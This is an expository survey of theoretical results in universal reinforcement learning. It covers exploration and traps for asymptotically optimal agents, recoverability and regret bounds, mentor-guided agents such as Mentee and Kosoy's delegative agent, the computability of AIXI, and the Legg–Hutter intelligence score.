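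The games were rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with an exploitable habit, simplified three-card poker, and a search for a goal on a 4-by-4 grid. The results covered eight runs per game, with 100,000 steps for the AIQI version and 10,000 for the AIXI version. AIQI did better in all three games when recent average reward was plotted against computing time. The AIXI version can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation.

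The comparison is better evidence for AIQI's speed than for its theorem, because the version tested did not meet the theorem's conditions. It used returns over H = 2 to 12 steps and inserted them every N = H steps, but the theorem requires N > H. It also used only 9 return levels in two of the games and 13 in the third, while the theorem requires more than 10 for any ε below 1, and at least 100 for ε = 0.1 even ignoring the discount factor. Exploration started at 99.9% and took about 46,000 steps to fall to a constant 1%. Catt and colleagues reported a similar pattern for Self-AIXI, whose approximation outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two others.

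## What does the guarantee cost where mistakes cannot be undone?

An asymptotically optimal agent keeps testing actions that look worse than the ones it prefers. A failed test in a bandit loses a reward or two, but in an environment with traps it can forfeit all future reward. The gap doesn't include this loss, because it compares the agent with the best it could do from inside the trap. Leike and colleagues warned in 2016 that such an agent has to explore every trap, since any of them might contain hidden treasure. In 2020 Cohen and colleagues proved that, under one condition on the environment, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so.

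### Why the agent has to try everything

The condition is the No Heaven Assumption, which requires that no course of action in the true environment μ brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to 1. Formally, the upper limit of the value over time is below 1 with probability 1. The assumption still allows the agent to receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, for example by repeatedly pulling a lever that gives 1 with probability 0.75. A lever that always gives 1 would violate it.

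Suppose an agent can earn at most 0.9 per step, and its path keeps leading past the edge of a cliff. Each jump destroys the agent with probability 0.1 and otherwise earns nothing. Imagine that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent jumps seven times, survives, and never jumps again, although it returns to the edge infinitely often.

Let ν be an environment that copies μ until the eighth jump and gives a reward of 1 at every step after that. Like the altered environments in the earlier impossibility proofs, ν is computable and gives the agent the same history as μ until that jump. Whenever the agent stands at the edge in ν, jumping has a value of 1, but the agent gets at most 0.9. The gap between these values is therefore at least 0.1 infinitely often, which contradicts strong optimality.

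The agent can't avoid this by acting at random. On a history where it never jumps again, its probability of ever jumping again must go to zero, so the chance of reaching heaven eventually adds almost nothing to its value in ν.

The general result, the Try Everything Lemma, applies to any computable deterministic policy, any number of steps m, and any situation that a program can recognise and that occurs infinitely often. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent follows that policy for m consecutive steps from that situation infinitely many times.

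The lemma covers even long plans, although under geometric discounting a heaven that opens only after 100 unrewarded steps is worth almost nothing at the outset. The proof therefore adds one step at a time. The agent must take the first step of the plan infinitely often. Each time it does, the second step might open heaven immediately, which would be worth 1 at that point, so the agent must also take the first two steps in a row infinitely often. The same argument applies to each later step, up to the hundredth.

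One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent must eventually settle such questions.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

An event is anything that can happen in the course of the agent's infinite history, such as its destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an event *accessible infinitely often* if there are a computable deterministic policy, a recognisable situation, a number of steps k and a probability ε > 0 such that

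- the situation occurs infinitely often, and
- following the policy for k steps from that situation always brings the event about with a probability above ε.

If no such combination exists, the event becomes inaccessible. Under the No Heaven Assumption, strong optimality provably implies that every event happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1.

The proof uses only the lemma and multiplication. If destruction stays accessible, the agent follows the destructive policy repeatedly, and each attempt leaves it intact with probability at most 1 − ε. In the cliff example, the chance of surviving 44 jumps is 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 1%, and it approaches zero as the jumps continue.

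For weak optimality the result is slightly weaker. Every event either happens or stops being *regularly* accessible. A situation occurs regularly if its share of all steps doesn't shrink to zero. The theorem therefore applies if the agent stands at the edge on every tenth step, but not if it stands there only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The theorem doesn't settle whether a weakly optimal agent survives in the second case, because such an agent can keep making mistakes as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time.

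The theorems don't depend on any particular definition of destruction. Destruction could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. Cohen and colleagues avoid choosing a definition, partly because an agent might arrange for a copy of itself to continue on another machine.

They call the agent incapacitated if it can no longer do anything that would lead to its destruction. A person or an autopilot with no dangerous options left has lost a great deal of ordinary capacity, though a chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself. They point out that even a pen gives a patient in a mental hospital the means of self-destruction.

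This reading goes beyond the proof. The definition requires a single ε for all opportunities, so destruction also becomes inaccessible if its probability halves at each new opportunity. An agent that kept adding backups until no accident was likely to destroy it would meet the definition, although "incapacitated" would describe it poorly.

### What the argument depends on

The proof assumes nothing about the agent except that it is asymptotically optimal, so the result holds however cleverly the agent explores. AIXI avoids the result only because it isn't asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring, given the risk.

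They add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything even when they could reach heaven. An agent with a fixed rate of random actions, such as AIQI, must do the same even without the No Heaven Assumption, because each time a k-step route to destruction opens, it has at least some fixed chance of taking it. If one of an agent's two actions would destroy it at any step, and it acted randomly on 0.1% of steps, it would last at most 2,000 steps on average.

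The No Heaven Assumption excludes little. It fails if the agent can get nearly the highest conceivable reward nearly all the time, because then there is nothing better to look for. Designers could exploit this by giving the agent near-maximal reward forever and letting it recognise this. But the agent could then stop exploring, which, as Cohen and colleagues note, would basically freeze its policy. Whether the assumption holds also depends on the scale of rewards. If a task never gives a reward above 0.99 and the agent considers a reward of 1 possible, the assumption holds.

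A more serious objection concerns the class of environments. In the discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader argues that people needn't explore so exhaustively because they know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow. Cohen replies that people are only pretty sure of this, and that more realistic uncertainty still forces a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

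The proof depends on the class containing copies of the true environment, altered so that one more attempt at something dangerous leads to heaven. The theorem does not apply if a designer excludes all such copies, but to do that safely, the designer must know in advance which dangerous actions lead to nothing worth having.

The theorems also don't determine when the destruction happens. An agent can postpone the dangerous tests for a billion steps, because no finite stretch of time affects the guarantee.

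### When every mistake can be repaired

Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from anything. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that, for some purposes, it is enough that every state is escapable, meaning that the agent can get from it to the states that the optimal policy keeps visiting. A robot that can be destroyed beyond recovery violates even this condition.

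Leike and colleagues formulate a condition that doesn't refer to states. Let h⋆ be the history after t − 1 steps of the optimal policy in μ, and h′ the history after t − 1 steps of some other policy π. The environment is *recoverable* if

sup |E(V⋆(μ, h⋆)) − E(V⋆(μ, h′))| → 0 as t grows,

where the supremum runs over all policies π. An agent that did its worst for t − 1 steps and then switched to the optimal policy could therefore expect almost the same value from then on as one that had been optimal all along. (Ryabko and Hutter's condition of the same name concerns long-run average reward instead.)

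Recoverability makes it possible to judge the agent from the start of its life. Its *regret* over m steps is the highest expected total reward any policy could have collected in those steps, minus the agent's expected total. Rewards are not discounted, so regret includes the full loss from a fatal first step. Regret is sublinear if the average regret per step goes to zero as m grows.

By the 2016 theorem, an agent has sublinear regret if it is asymptotically optimal in mean in a recoverable environment and the discount function meets two conditions. The discount weights are always positive and decrease over time, and the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

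The proof combines two comparisons. Optimality in mean brings the agent's expected value close to the best available from its own histories. Recoverability brings that best value close to the best available from any rival's histories. From some step t₀ onwards, no rival therefore has an expected value more than ε above the agent's. A lemma then bounds the regret over m steps by

t₀ + ε · (m − t₀ + 1) + (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) · Hₘ(ε),

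where Hₘ(ε) is the effective horizon at step m.

Suppose ε is 0.01, t₀ is 10,000 and the weights are exp(−√k)/√k. At step 1,000,000 the horizon is about 9,200 steps, and the bound is about 29,000 lost rewards, or 2.9% of the total. After a billion steps the bound is 1.03% of the total, and a smaller ε lowers the long-run share further. If the horizon grew in proportion to age, the last term would remain a fixed share of m and the argument would fail.

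Thompson sampling is optimal in mean, so under such a discount function it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of its class. The theorem gives no rate. Its converse is false, because the earlier bandit agent that pulls the worse lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has sublinear regret but is not optimal in mean.

### Why geometric discounting makes recovery hard

Geometric discounting satisfies the theorem's condition on weights but makes recoverability very hard to satisfy. Suppose there are two rooms, where one gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives none, and moving between them takes one unrewarded step. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent in the wrong room can get a value of 0.9 and an agent in the right one a value of 1. The 0.1 difference is the same at every age, so the environment isn't recoverable, even though the agent can return in one step. Under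 the weights exp(−√k)/√k, the step back has about 0.5% of the remaining weight at step 10,000 and 0.05% at step 1,000,000, so the difference in value goes to zero.

Leike and colleagues explain that with a constant horizon, an environment would have to allow faster and faster recovery as time passes to meet the condition. If the horizon grows without limit, the condition holds in every weakly communicating environment with finitely many states. An environment is weakly communicating, roughly, if the agent can always get back to the states that matter in the long run.

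Without recoverability, even an agent that knows its environment can have linear regret. Suppose it starts in a room that gives a reward of 0.1 per step, and a room that gives 1 per step is 50 unrewarded steps away. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 received 50 steps later is worth about 0.005 at the start, so the optimal policy is to stay. Over a million steps, the agent loses about 900,000 in total reward, although nothing in this environment is irreversible.

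The two kinds of guarantee are therefore hard to combine. Inq's proof requires a bounded horizon, and few environments are recoverable with one. Thompson sampling can use a growing horizon, but its gap is known to go to zero only in expectation.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

If the environment may contain traps, someone who knows about them could explore in the agent's place. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen advises, "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." The paper therefore introduces Mentee, an agent that never explores on its own initiative.

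At each step, Mentee lets a mentor choose the action with probability β. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its mixture of all computable environments. The rule for β resembles Inq's exploration rule:

β = Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m+1)) · min{1, η · G(m, k)/m}.

Here η is a positive constant, m runs over all lengths of time, and k runs from 0 to m − 1, or to Mentee's age if that is smaller. G(m, k) is the information about the environment and the mentor's policy that Mentee, k steps ago, expected to gain from m steps of the mentor's actions. Mentee has a separate prior over possible mentors, and both priors must have finite entropy and give the truth positive weight.

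Suppose η is 0.1 and the expected information gain from watching the mentor is about one bit per step. Mentee then defers to the mentor on about 10% of steps. When the expected gain has fallen to 0.01 bits per step, it defers on about 0.1%.

Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees for any bounded horizon, both with probability 1:

1. The probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero.
2. The lower limit of Mentee's value minus the mentor's value, from the same history, is at least zero.

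The first holds for the same reason that Inq's exploration fades. Once little remains to learn from the mentor, Mentee accurately forecasts what the mentor's policy and its own policy would achieve. If the mentor's policy were clearly better, these forecasts would show it and Mentee would change its behaviour. Mentee may also surpass the mentor, which pure imitation cannot do.

In exchange, Mentee is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy. If the mentor never pulls the third lever and Mentee expects little from it, Mentee may never discover a better reward there. Mentee is therefore not asymptotically optimal, and the lemma doesn't imply that it must try everything.

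Mentee also has no guarantee of survival. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it may generalise poorly and destroy itself while pursuing reward. The second guarantee would still hold, because a mentor who took over after that could do no better. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) criticise asymptotic optimality because it can hold even after such a failure, and they place the reward guarantees in Cohen's work with mentors in the same category.

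### Mentee in a grid with traps

The experiment added traps to the kind of 10-by-10 grid used to test Inq, with reward dispensers at least five moves from the start. Each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2, and entering one gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random.

Cohen and colleagues compared approximations of Mentee, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling over 20 runs. Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling explored until they fell into traps. Mentee achieved a higher average reward than all three and than its own mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on 6.7 ± 2.5% of its steps.

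The experiment shows that a poor but safe mentor can be enough for good performance. It is less informative as a comparison of exploration methods, because only Mentee had a mentor who knew where every trap was. Mentee was also slow to stop deferring to the mentor, and its approximate planner took time to bring it back to a dispenser after the mentor had led it away.

### Asking before a dangerous step

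*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) requires low regret from the start, so it defines a trap as a state that forces regret to grow in proportion to time. An agent cannot guarantee low regret on its own if the class contains two environments where the safe action in each is fatal in the other. It needs either outside help or a class without such unavoidable traps. A class can contain traps and still be learnable if, for example, the agent can safely read a sign that shows which action is fatal.

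Kosoy doesn't regard prior knowledge as a strong assumption, since people who can perform a task already have it. The difficulty is transferring it to the algorithm. Such knowledge is often partly intuitive, so an advisor may be easier to provide than a formal specification. Kosoy's agent can delegate any action to an advisor who never enters a trap and who, in every state, takes a long-term optimal action with a probability above some ε.

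The agent uses a cautious form of Thompson sampling. It considers hypotheses about the environment and the advisor's habits, discarding any whose probability falls below a threshold. It draws one hypothesis and works out the optimal action under it. If every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action in the current state, the agent treats the action as safe and takes it. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor and learns from the advisor's choice.

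Kosoy's agent asks for help when an action might be unsafe. With two unmarked doors, one of them fatal, it is certain to delegate its first move, because whichever door it considers opening, there is a hypothesis under which the advisor would never open it. The agent then learns from the advisor's choice which door is safe. Mentee defers according to how much there is to learn. At its first step only the terms with k = 0 contribute to β, so it defers with a probability of at most about 0.64. In at least one of the two environments, it therefore opens the fatal door with a probability of at least 0.17.

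The agent can end up performing much better than its advisor. In a bandit with ten levers, where every action is safe, an advisor who pulls levers at random takes the best action with probability 0.1, which satisfies the condition for any ε below 0.1.

Kosoy's bound on regret, where regret is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4) for a discount factor γ, and the number of delegations is of the order of (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Making the agent look 10,000 times further ahead divides the bound on regret by ten and multiplies the delegations by about ten. With 100 hypotheses, the bound's other factors exceed 1,000, so even leaving aside an unspecified constant, the bound is informative only for agents that look more than a trillion steps ahead. The theorem covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer must set the algorithm's parameters for a particular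 γ.

Plaut and colleagues remove the restriction to finitely many states. Their agent asks for help when its situation is unlike any it has seen, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar states. This requires a measure of distance between states and assumes that knowledge transfers less reliably as the distance grows. They prove that the agent's average regret against the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help both go to zero, even when mistakes are irreversible.

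| | Mentee | Kosoy's agent | Plaut and colleagues' agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | All computable ones | Finitely many Markov decision processes with finitely many states | Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, where knowledge carries over between similar states |
| What the agent approaches or exceeds | The mentor, taking over from the agent's present history | The optimal policy, from the start | The mentor, from the start |
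| Are fatal mistakes counted? | No | Yes | Yes |

An infinite state space makes regret grow faster. If describing a state takes n numbers, the regret of Plaut and colleagues' agent over T steps grows roughly like T raised to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2). Leaving constants aside, regret over a million steps is about 3% of the number of steps for n = 1 and about 53% for n = 10.

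## What is left when the agent must be computable or learn in finite time?

The regret bounds of Kosoy and of Plaut and colleagues hold for restricted kinds of Markov decision process. BayesExp, Thompson sampling, Inq and AIQI can handle all computable environments, but they have no such bounds and are not computable themselves. An agent that someone could run has to give up part of the guarantee, and how much depends on the class of environments and on what counts as success.

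### How far AIXI is from a program

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) measured how uncomputable AIXI is. The mildest useful kind of uncomputability is limit computability, where a program's estimates converge to the right value but we can't tell how close they are. Some reflective oracles are also limit computable. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal agent should be at least limit computable, because an ordinary computer can't approximate anything beyond that level.

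AIXI is not computable for any choice of universal Turing machine. Suppose a program did compute AIXI's policy. Then some computable environment would give a reward of 0 as long as the agent follows that policy and 1 forever after its first departure. In that environment, AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from following the policy, while departing would be worth at least the environment's prior weight. AIXI would therefore depart from its own policy, a contradiction.

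In its original form, AIXI isn't even limit computable. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly the same value. Either action would do, but a program that produces a converging sequence of estimates for each may never be able to confirm that the limits are equal. An agent that accepts any action whose value is within ε of the best doesn't need to confirm this.

The other obstacle is Hutter's definition of value over an infinite horizon. Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output, as if the world had ended, and the definition counts only rewards in futures that go on forever. Given a choice between a reward of 1 after which the world ends and a reward of 0.01 followed by no further reward forever, an agent using this definition chooses the 0.01. Leike and Hutter instead count every reward received. With both changes, AIXI becomes limit computable. The loss stays small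 because the tolerance ε can shrink over time at any computable rate.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, expect that BayesExp isn't limit computable as it stands, because it follows exactly optimal policies for reward and for information. They replace both policies with approximations whose errors shrink over time. The resulting agent is limit computable and weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones, if its horizon is short enough relative to its age.

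But an agent has to act at some point. If a designer stops the estimates after a computable amount of work at each step, the agent is an ordinary deterministic program. An environment can simulate that program and reward every action except the one it chooses, so the agent never receives any reward. Limit computability lets a researcher approximate what the ideal agent would do in a given situation, but it doesn't provide an agent that acts on time and keeps the guarantee.

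### Do random bits help?

An environment can't predict coin tosses, so a program with a source of random bits might avoid this problem. Lattimore and Hutter left the question open in 2011, though they thought success unlikely. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* had already dealt with the corresponding question for predictors. If a source always emits the bit that a randomized predictor is less likely to guess, the predictor can't do better than chance. The argument carries over to agents in a few lines.

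For any program that reads the history and some random bits and then pulls one of two levers, there is a computable, deterministic environment that limits its expected reward to at most 0.501 per step, from any history and under any discounting. At each step, the environment enumerates the possible random bits until it has estimated the probability of each pull to within 0.001. It then gives a reward of 1 for the lever with the lower estimate and 0 for the other. The program pulls the rewarded lever with a true probability of at most 0.501. An agent programmed with the environment's rule can do the same calculation and get a reward of 1 at every step.

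The gap is therefore at least 0.499 at every step, and more precise estimates bring this bound arbitrarily close to 1/2. No computable agent, with or without random bits, can be weakly optimal, optimal in mean or asymptotically ε-optimal for any ε below 1/2 in the class of all computable environments. If there are ten levers and only the one the agent is least likely to pull gives a reward, the agent gets about a tenth of the available reward.

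An agent does better with random bits than in the deterministic case, where it gets nothing. The argument does not apply to Thompson sampling and Inq, because no program can compute their action probabilities.

### Classes that a program can list

Designers can also restrict the agent to a smaller class of environments. Lattimore and Hutter point out that their burst explorer needs only computation and random bits if every environment in the class is computable and a program can list them all. Their example is deterministic Markov decision processes with finitely many states and rational rewards. A program can list these in order of size. With two actions and three states, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible transition tables. The explorer also has to plan in its current model, but Leike and Hutter show that for a known computable environment, a program can find a policy within any ε of the best.

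No program can list all computable environments, because no program can determine in general whether another program will always produce an answer. With a time limit, listing becomes possible. For example, a program can list the environments with rational rewards whose programs take at most 10¹² · 2ᵗ operations to respond at step t. It lists all programs and substitutes a reward of 0 whenever one runs over its limit. Under geometric discounting, a burst explorer with random bits is then weakly optimal in this class, which includes almost any environment one could want to simulate.

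The environment that runs the explorer's own program must lie outside this class, because the explorer takes longer to choose an action than the limit allows. The agent therefore needs more computing time than the environments it faces. Legg similarly proves that one short program can learn to predict every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ operations to compute. The same holds for any faster-growing computable limit. Legg calls the problem trivial in this form, since the predictor can use far more time than the source.

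### Powerful programs must be complex

Legg's main results limit the complexity of the source instead of its computing time. For every n, there is a computable predictor that learns all sequences with a program of at most n bits, meaning that it eventually stops making mistakes on each one.

This predictor has a built-in number h, the number of programs of at most n bits that generate an infinite sequence. To predict bit k + 1, it runs all programs of at most n bits side by side until h of them have each produced k + 1 bits, then copies bit k + 1 from one whose first k bits match those seen so far. Since h is less than 2ⁿ⁺¹, storing it takes about n + 2 log₂ n bits, so for n = 1,000 the predictor is about 1,020 bits long, plus a constant.

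For any predictor, one can build a source that defeats it and is more complex than the predictor by only a constant. A predictor much shorter than n bits therefore fails on some sequence in the class.

The existence proof gives no method for finding h. Legg shows that for large n, even if we found a suitable program some other way, we couldn't prove that it works. A program could search all proofs in a consistent formal system until it found one showing that a certain predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, and then print that predictor. Most of this search program is the same for every n. If that part takes 1,000 bits and writing down n = 10,000 takes another 20 or so, then a successful search would mean that a program of about 1,020 bits prints a predictor whose shortest program has roughly 10,000 bits, which is a contradiction. So the search never finds such a proof. For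 reasonable choices of formal system and machine, Legg puts the threshold at around n = 1,000.

Legg extends both conclusions to reinforcement learning, since an agent has to predict its rewards. Computable agents that succeed in every deterministic environment of up to 10,000 bits provably exist, but no proof can identify one. Legg infers that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. The argument applies to guarantees that cover every source up to a given complexity. The difficulty comes from sequences that take enormously long to compute, so limiting the source's computation time removes it, as with the short predictor that has a proof.

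### Counting mistakes in a finite class

For a finite class of environments, one can bound the number of mistakes. *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) studies optimistic agents. When the environments are deterministic, the agent keeps a list of those that fit its history, picks the pair of environment and policy with the highest value, and follows that policy until an observation contradicts that environment.

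Each contradiction removes at least one environment from the list, so a class of N environments allows at most N − 1 contradictions. After the last contradiction, the agent receives the reward it expected from its chosen environment. This reward is at least the true optimum, because the true environment was also on the list. The agent is then exactly optimal, even if it has chosen the wrong environment.

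Before that, it can fall short by more than ε only if a contradiction is coming within the effective horizon. With a discount factor of γ and values between 0 and 1, the number of such steps is at most

(N − 1) · ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is about 46 steps per contradiction, or 46,000 steps for 1,000 environments. If the class contains an environment for every program of up to 100 bits, the bound is about 10³² steps.

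Sunehag and Hutter describe this linear dependence on N as the best possible in general, but they improve on it for classes with more structure. They build environments from *laws*, each of which predicts only some features of what comes next. Suppose there are 20 levers, each of which either always pays or never does. That makes 2²⁰ environments, or about a million, but only 40 laws, such as "lever 7 pays". Each contradiction eliminates a law, and with it every environment that contains that law. An environment needs 20 laws, one for each lever, so there can be at most 40 − 20 = 20 contradictions. The bound falls from 48 million steps to about 920.

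In stochastic environments, a single observation usually doesn't rule out any environment. In *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) still prove a bound on an agent's sample complexity for any finite class of such environments. Sample complexity is the number of steps on which the agent's value is more than ε below the optimum, and the agent may exceed the bound with a small probability δ.

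Their agent, MERL, looks for the policy and the two remaining environments for which the predicted returns differ most. If the difference is large, MERL follows that policy for one horizon and compares the actual return with both predictions. It discards an environment once its accumulated prediction errors are too large to be due to chance. Algorithms for Markov decision processes usually count how often one state follows another, but here the same history never occurs twice, so MERL tests predicted returns instead. When no large differences remain, it follows the optimal policy for any one of the remaining environments.

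With values between 0 and 1, the bound is of the order of

N/(ε²(1 − γ)),

apart from logarithmic factors. Some classes of N environments, which amount to bandits with N levers, require about this many steps from any agent, so only those factors could be improved in general. The constants are large, however. For 1,000 environments, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the explicit version of the bound exceeds 10¹⁵ steps.

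Sunehag and Hutter object that MERL explores differences that don't matter. It may investigate an option worth between 0 and 0.3 when another is guaranteed to give 0.9. An optimistic agent would ignore the poor option. They prove that such an agent matches MERL's bound when it cares only about the next reward, and they conjecture that it does in general. Lattimore and colleagues point out a weakness in sample complexity as a measure. In some classes, the agent that minimizes it jumps straight into a trap, where it can make no further mistakes.

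### Why the bounds don't extend to all computable environments

These methods also work for some infinite classes. Here the distance between two environments is the largest difference in any policy's value between them, after any history. If a class is compact under this distance, then however small a margin is chosen, every environment in the class is within that margin of one in some finite set. For example, suppose one lever always gives 0.5 and another gives 1 with an unknown probability. That probability could take infinitely many values, but 50 evenly spaced values are enough to come within 0.01 of any of them. Lattimore and colleagues obtain almost the same bound for compact classes, with N as the number of environments in the finite set and a tolerance of 2ε. Sunehag and Hutter's *Optimistic agents are asymptotically optimal* proves asymptotic optimality for arbitrary finite or compact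 classes.

A countable class need not be compact, but an agent can consider more and more of it over time. For deterministic environments, Sunehag and Hutter describe an agent that adds the next environment on a list only when the number of contradictions so far is below a budget that grows with time. They state a theorem that such an agent, if it values only the next reward, is weakly optimal when the budget grows more slowly than the agent's age.

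The designer can choose the long-run rate of mistakes, but a lower rate means the true environment may join the list later. With a budget of √t, there are fewer than 1,000 contradictions in the first million steps, and environment number 1,000 joins the list at about step 1,000,000. A budget of log₂ t allows only about 20 contradictions over the same period, but environment number 1,000 then doesn't join until about step 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

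Lattimore and colleagues state that no agent has a finite bound covering every computable environment. A guessing game shows why. At each step, the agent guesses the next bit of a hidden string and receives 1 if it is right. The string has a million bits, followed by zeros forever. Every such string gives a computable environment, since a program can store it. Averaged over all strings, any agent expects to get half of the unseen bits right, so its average gap from the optimum is about 1/2 until near the end of the string. So on at least one string, the agent can expect to be more than 0.1 below the optimum on over 400,000 steps.

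Longer strings raise this number without limit, and the argument also applies to uncomputable agents and agents that act at random. Any bound on it must therefore depend on the environment. In this game, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the environment's complexity, while in Legg's earlier example, where only one of many buttons gives a reward, it grows exponentially with complexity.

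### Competing with other programs

One can also compare an agent with other programs of limited size and speed, rather than with the best policy in each environment. Hutter did this in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) with a computable version of AIXI, later called AIXItl. The designer limits each program to l bits in length and to computing time t per step. AIXItl runs all programs within these limits and takes the best output.

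To make the outputs comparable, each program must output an estimate of its own value along with its action. A program that overestimated its value could be chosen over a better one, so AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a certain length and admits only programs that provably never overestimate their value under AIXI's mixture. It then takes the action of the program with the highest estimate. Measured by these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof.

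*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives the total computing time per step as 2ˡ · t. If l is 100 bits and t is one second, a single step takes about 4 × 10²² years. Checking proofs adds set-up time, which *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* gives as of the order of L² · 2ᴸ for proofs of up to L bits. For 1,000-bit proofs, that is about 10³⁰⁷ operations, leaving out a constant.

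However long we waited, AIXItl would not be asymptotically optimal. It is designed to approximate AIXI's estimate of value, and nothing in that design makes it explore more than AIXI does. It is also a deterministic program, so some computable environment gives it no reward at any step.

Universal search, which Leonid Levin described in 1973, gives a similar guarantee for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. It runs all programs side by side, gives each l-bit program a share of about 2⁻ˡ of the computing time, and checks every answer. If an l-bit program solves a problem in time T, including the time to check its answer, universal search takes at most about 2ˡ · T. The factor 2ˡ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so over infinitely many instances, universal search is as fast as the best program up to a constant factor, which is about 10³⁰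 for a 100-bit program.

Because constants can be this large, it makes sense to measure work directly. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) compares systems by the performance they can reach at each work budget, with the same limit on outside information. It calls this performance "grasp" and success that takes a great deal of work "grind". AIXItl and universal search rely almost entirely on grind.

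Universal search can also check its answers easily, since a single division confirms a factor. An agent that receives a reward of 0.5 per step can't check in the same way whether other actions would have given it 1, and it may have to risk reward to find out.

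## Can an infinite family of tests measure how good an agent is?

A tester can often work out what an agent would have earned from an action it never takes, which the agent itself can't do. Someone who writes an environment's program may be able to find the best policy there and compare the agent with it. Across infinitely many environments, asymptotic optimality gives the tester only a pass or a fail, whereas the Legg–Hutter score makes any two agents comparable.

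### From infinitely many tests to one number

The Legg–Hutter score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν),

where the sum runs over all computable environments ν, K(ν) is the complexity of ν, and V(π, ν) is the value of π from the first step. The weights add up to at most 1 and no value exceeds 1, so the score can't exceed 1 either. Nearly all the weight lies on finitely many environments, so the infinitely many others barely affect the score.

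The original score in *Universal Intelligence* has no discounting, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* uses discounted values, which makes the score equal to the policy's value in AIXI's mixture. No agent can score exactly 0 or 1, because one computable environment always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0.

The score favours breadth. Legg and Hutter's example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which would score very low because chess carries little weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A simple program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation, and acts at random 10% of the time, would score higher. It would score higher still if it remembered the last two steps, because it could then learn tasks such as alternating between two actions.

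The weights depend on how complex an environment is, which may have little to do with how hard it is. For example, an environment can require a long program and still give full reward whatever the agent does.

### A higher score with a worse outcome

Suppose three environments have complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, and each has two levers. A fixed agent always pulls the left lever. A learner alternates between left and right for ten steps, then keeps pulling whichever lever gave more reward. The discount factor is 0.9.

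| Environment | Weight | Left pays | Right pays | Value of the fixed agent | Value of the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.69 |
| B | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 |
| C | 1/8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.66 |

Over these three environments, the fixed agent scores 0.75 and the learner 0.64, even though the learner is optimal in all three from step 11 onwards and the fixed agent never earns any reward in C. The first ten steps carry 65% of the discount weight, so the learner loses more by experimenting in A and B than it gains in C.

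In such a small class, an agent can do well by both standards. An agent that pulls left once and switches if it gets no reward scores 0.86 and acts optimally in every environment in the class from step 2. In the class of all computable environments, AIXI has the highest score but stops exploring too early to be asymptotically optimal.

Just below the highest score, an agent's score and its asymptotic optimality are almost independent. With a discount factor of 0.9, all steps after the 66th together carry less than 0.001 of the weight. An agent that copies AIXI for 66 steps and then behaves like Inq therefore scores within 0.001 of AIXI and is strongly asymptotically optimal. If it instead pulls one lever forever after step 66, it still scores within 0.001 of AIXI but is not asymptotically optimal. An agent that does as badly as possible for 66 steps and then behaves like Inq is strongly asymptotically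 optimal, even though its score is nearly the lowest possible.

Leike and Hutter use the same idea to prove that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. A program only has to store AIXI's actions for the first k steps in a table, although no general method can calculate the entries. A discount function that gives later rewards more weight requires a longer table, about 6,900 steps for a factor of 0.999. The score therefore mostly measures early performance in simple environments, which asymptotic optimality does not take into account.

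### Thompson sampling by both standards

Leike and colleagues showed in 2016 that Thompson sampling, which acts on one randomly drawn environment at a time, can score very well or very badly. Hutter's class contains the mixture ξ, so a prior can give ξ a weight of 0.999. If the other environments also average out to ξ, no observation changes that weight. The agent then has a 0.999 probability of drawing ξ at the first step, in which case it follows the Bayes-optimal policy for a whole horizon. With a horizon of 66 steps, its score is within 0.002 of the maximum.

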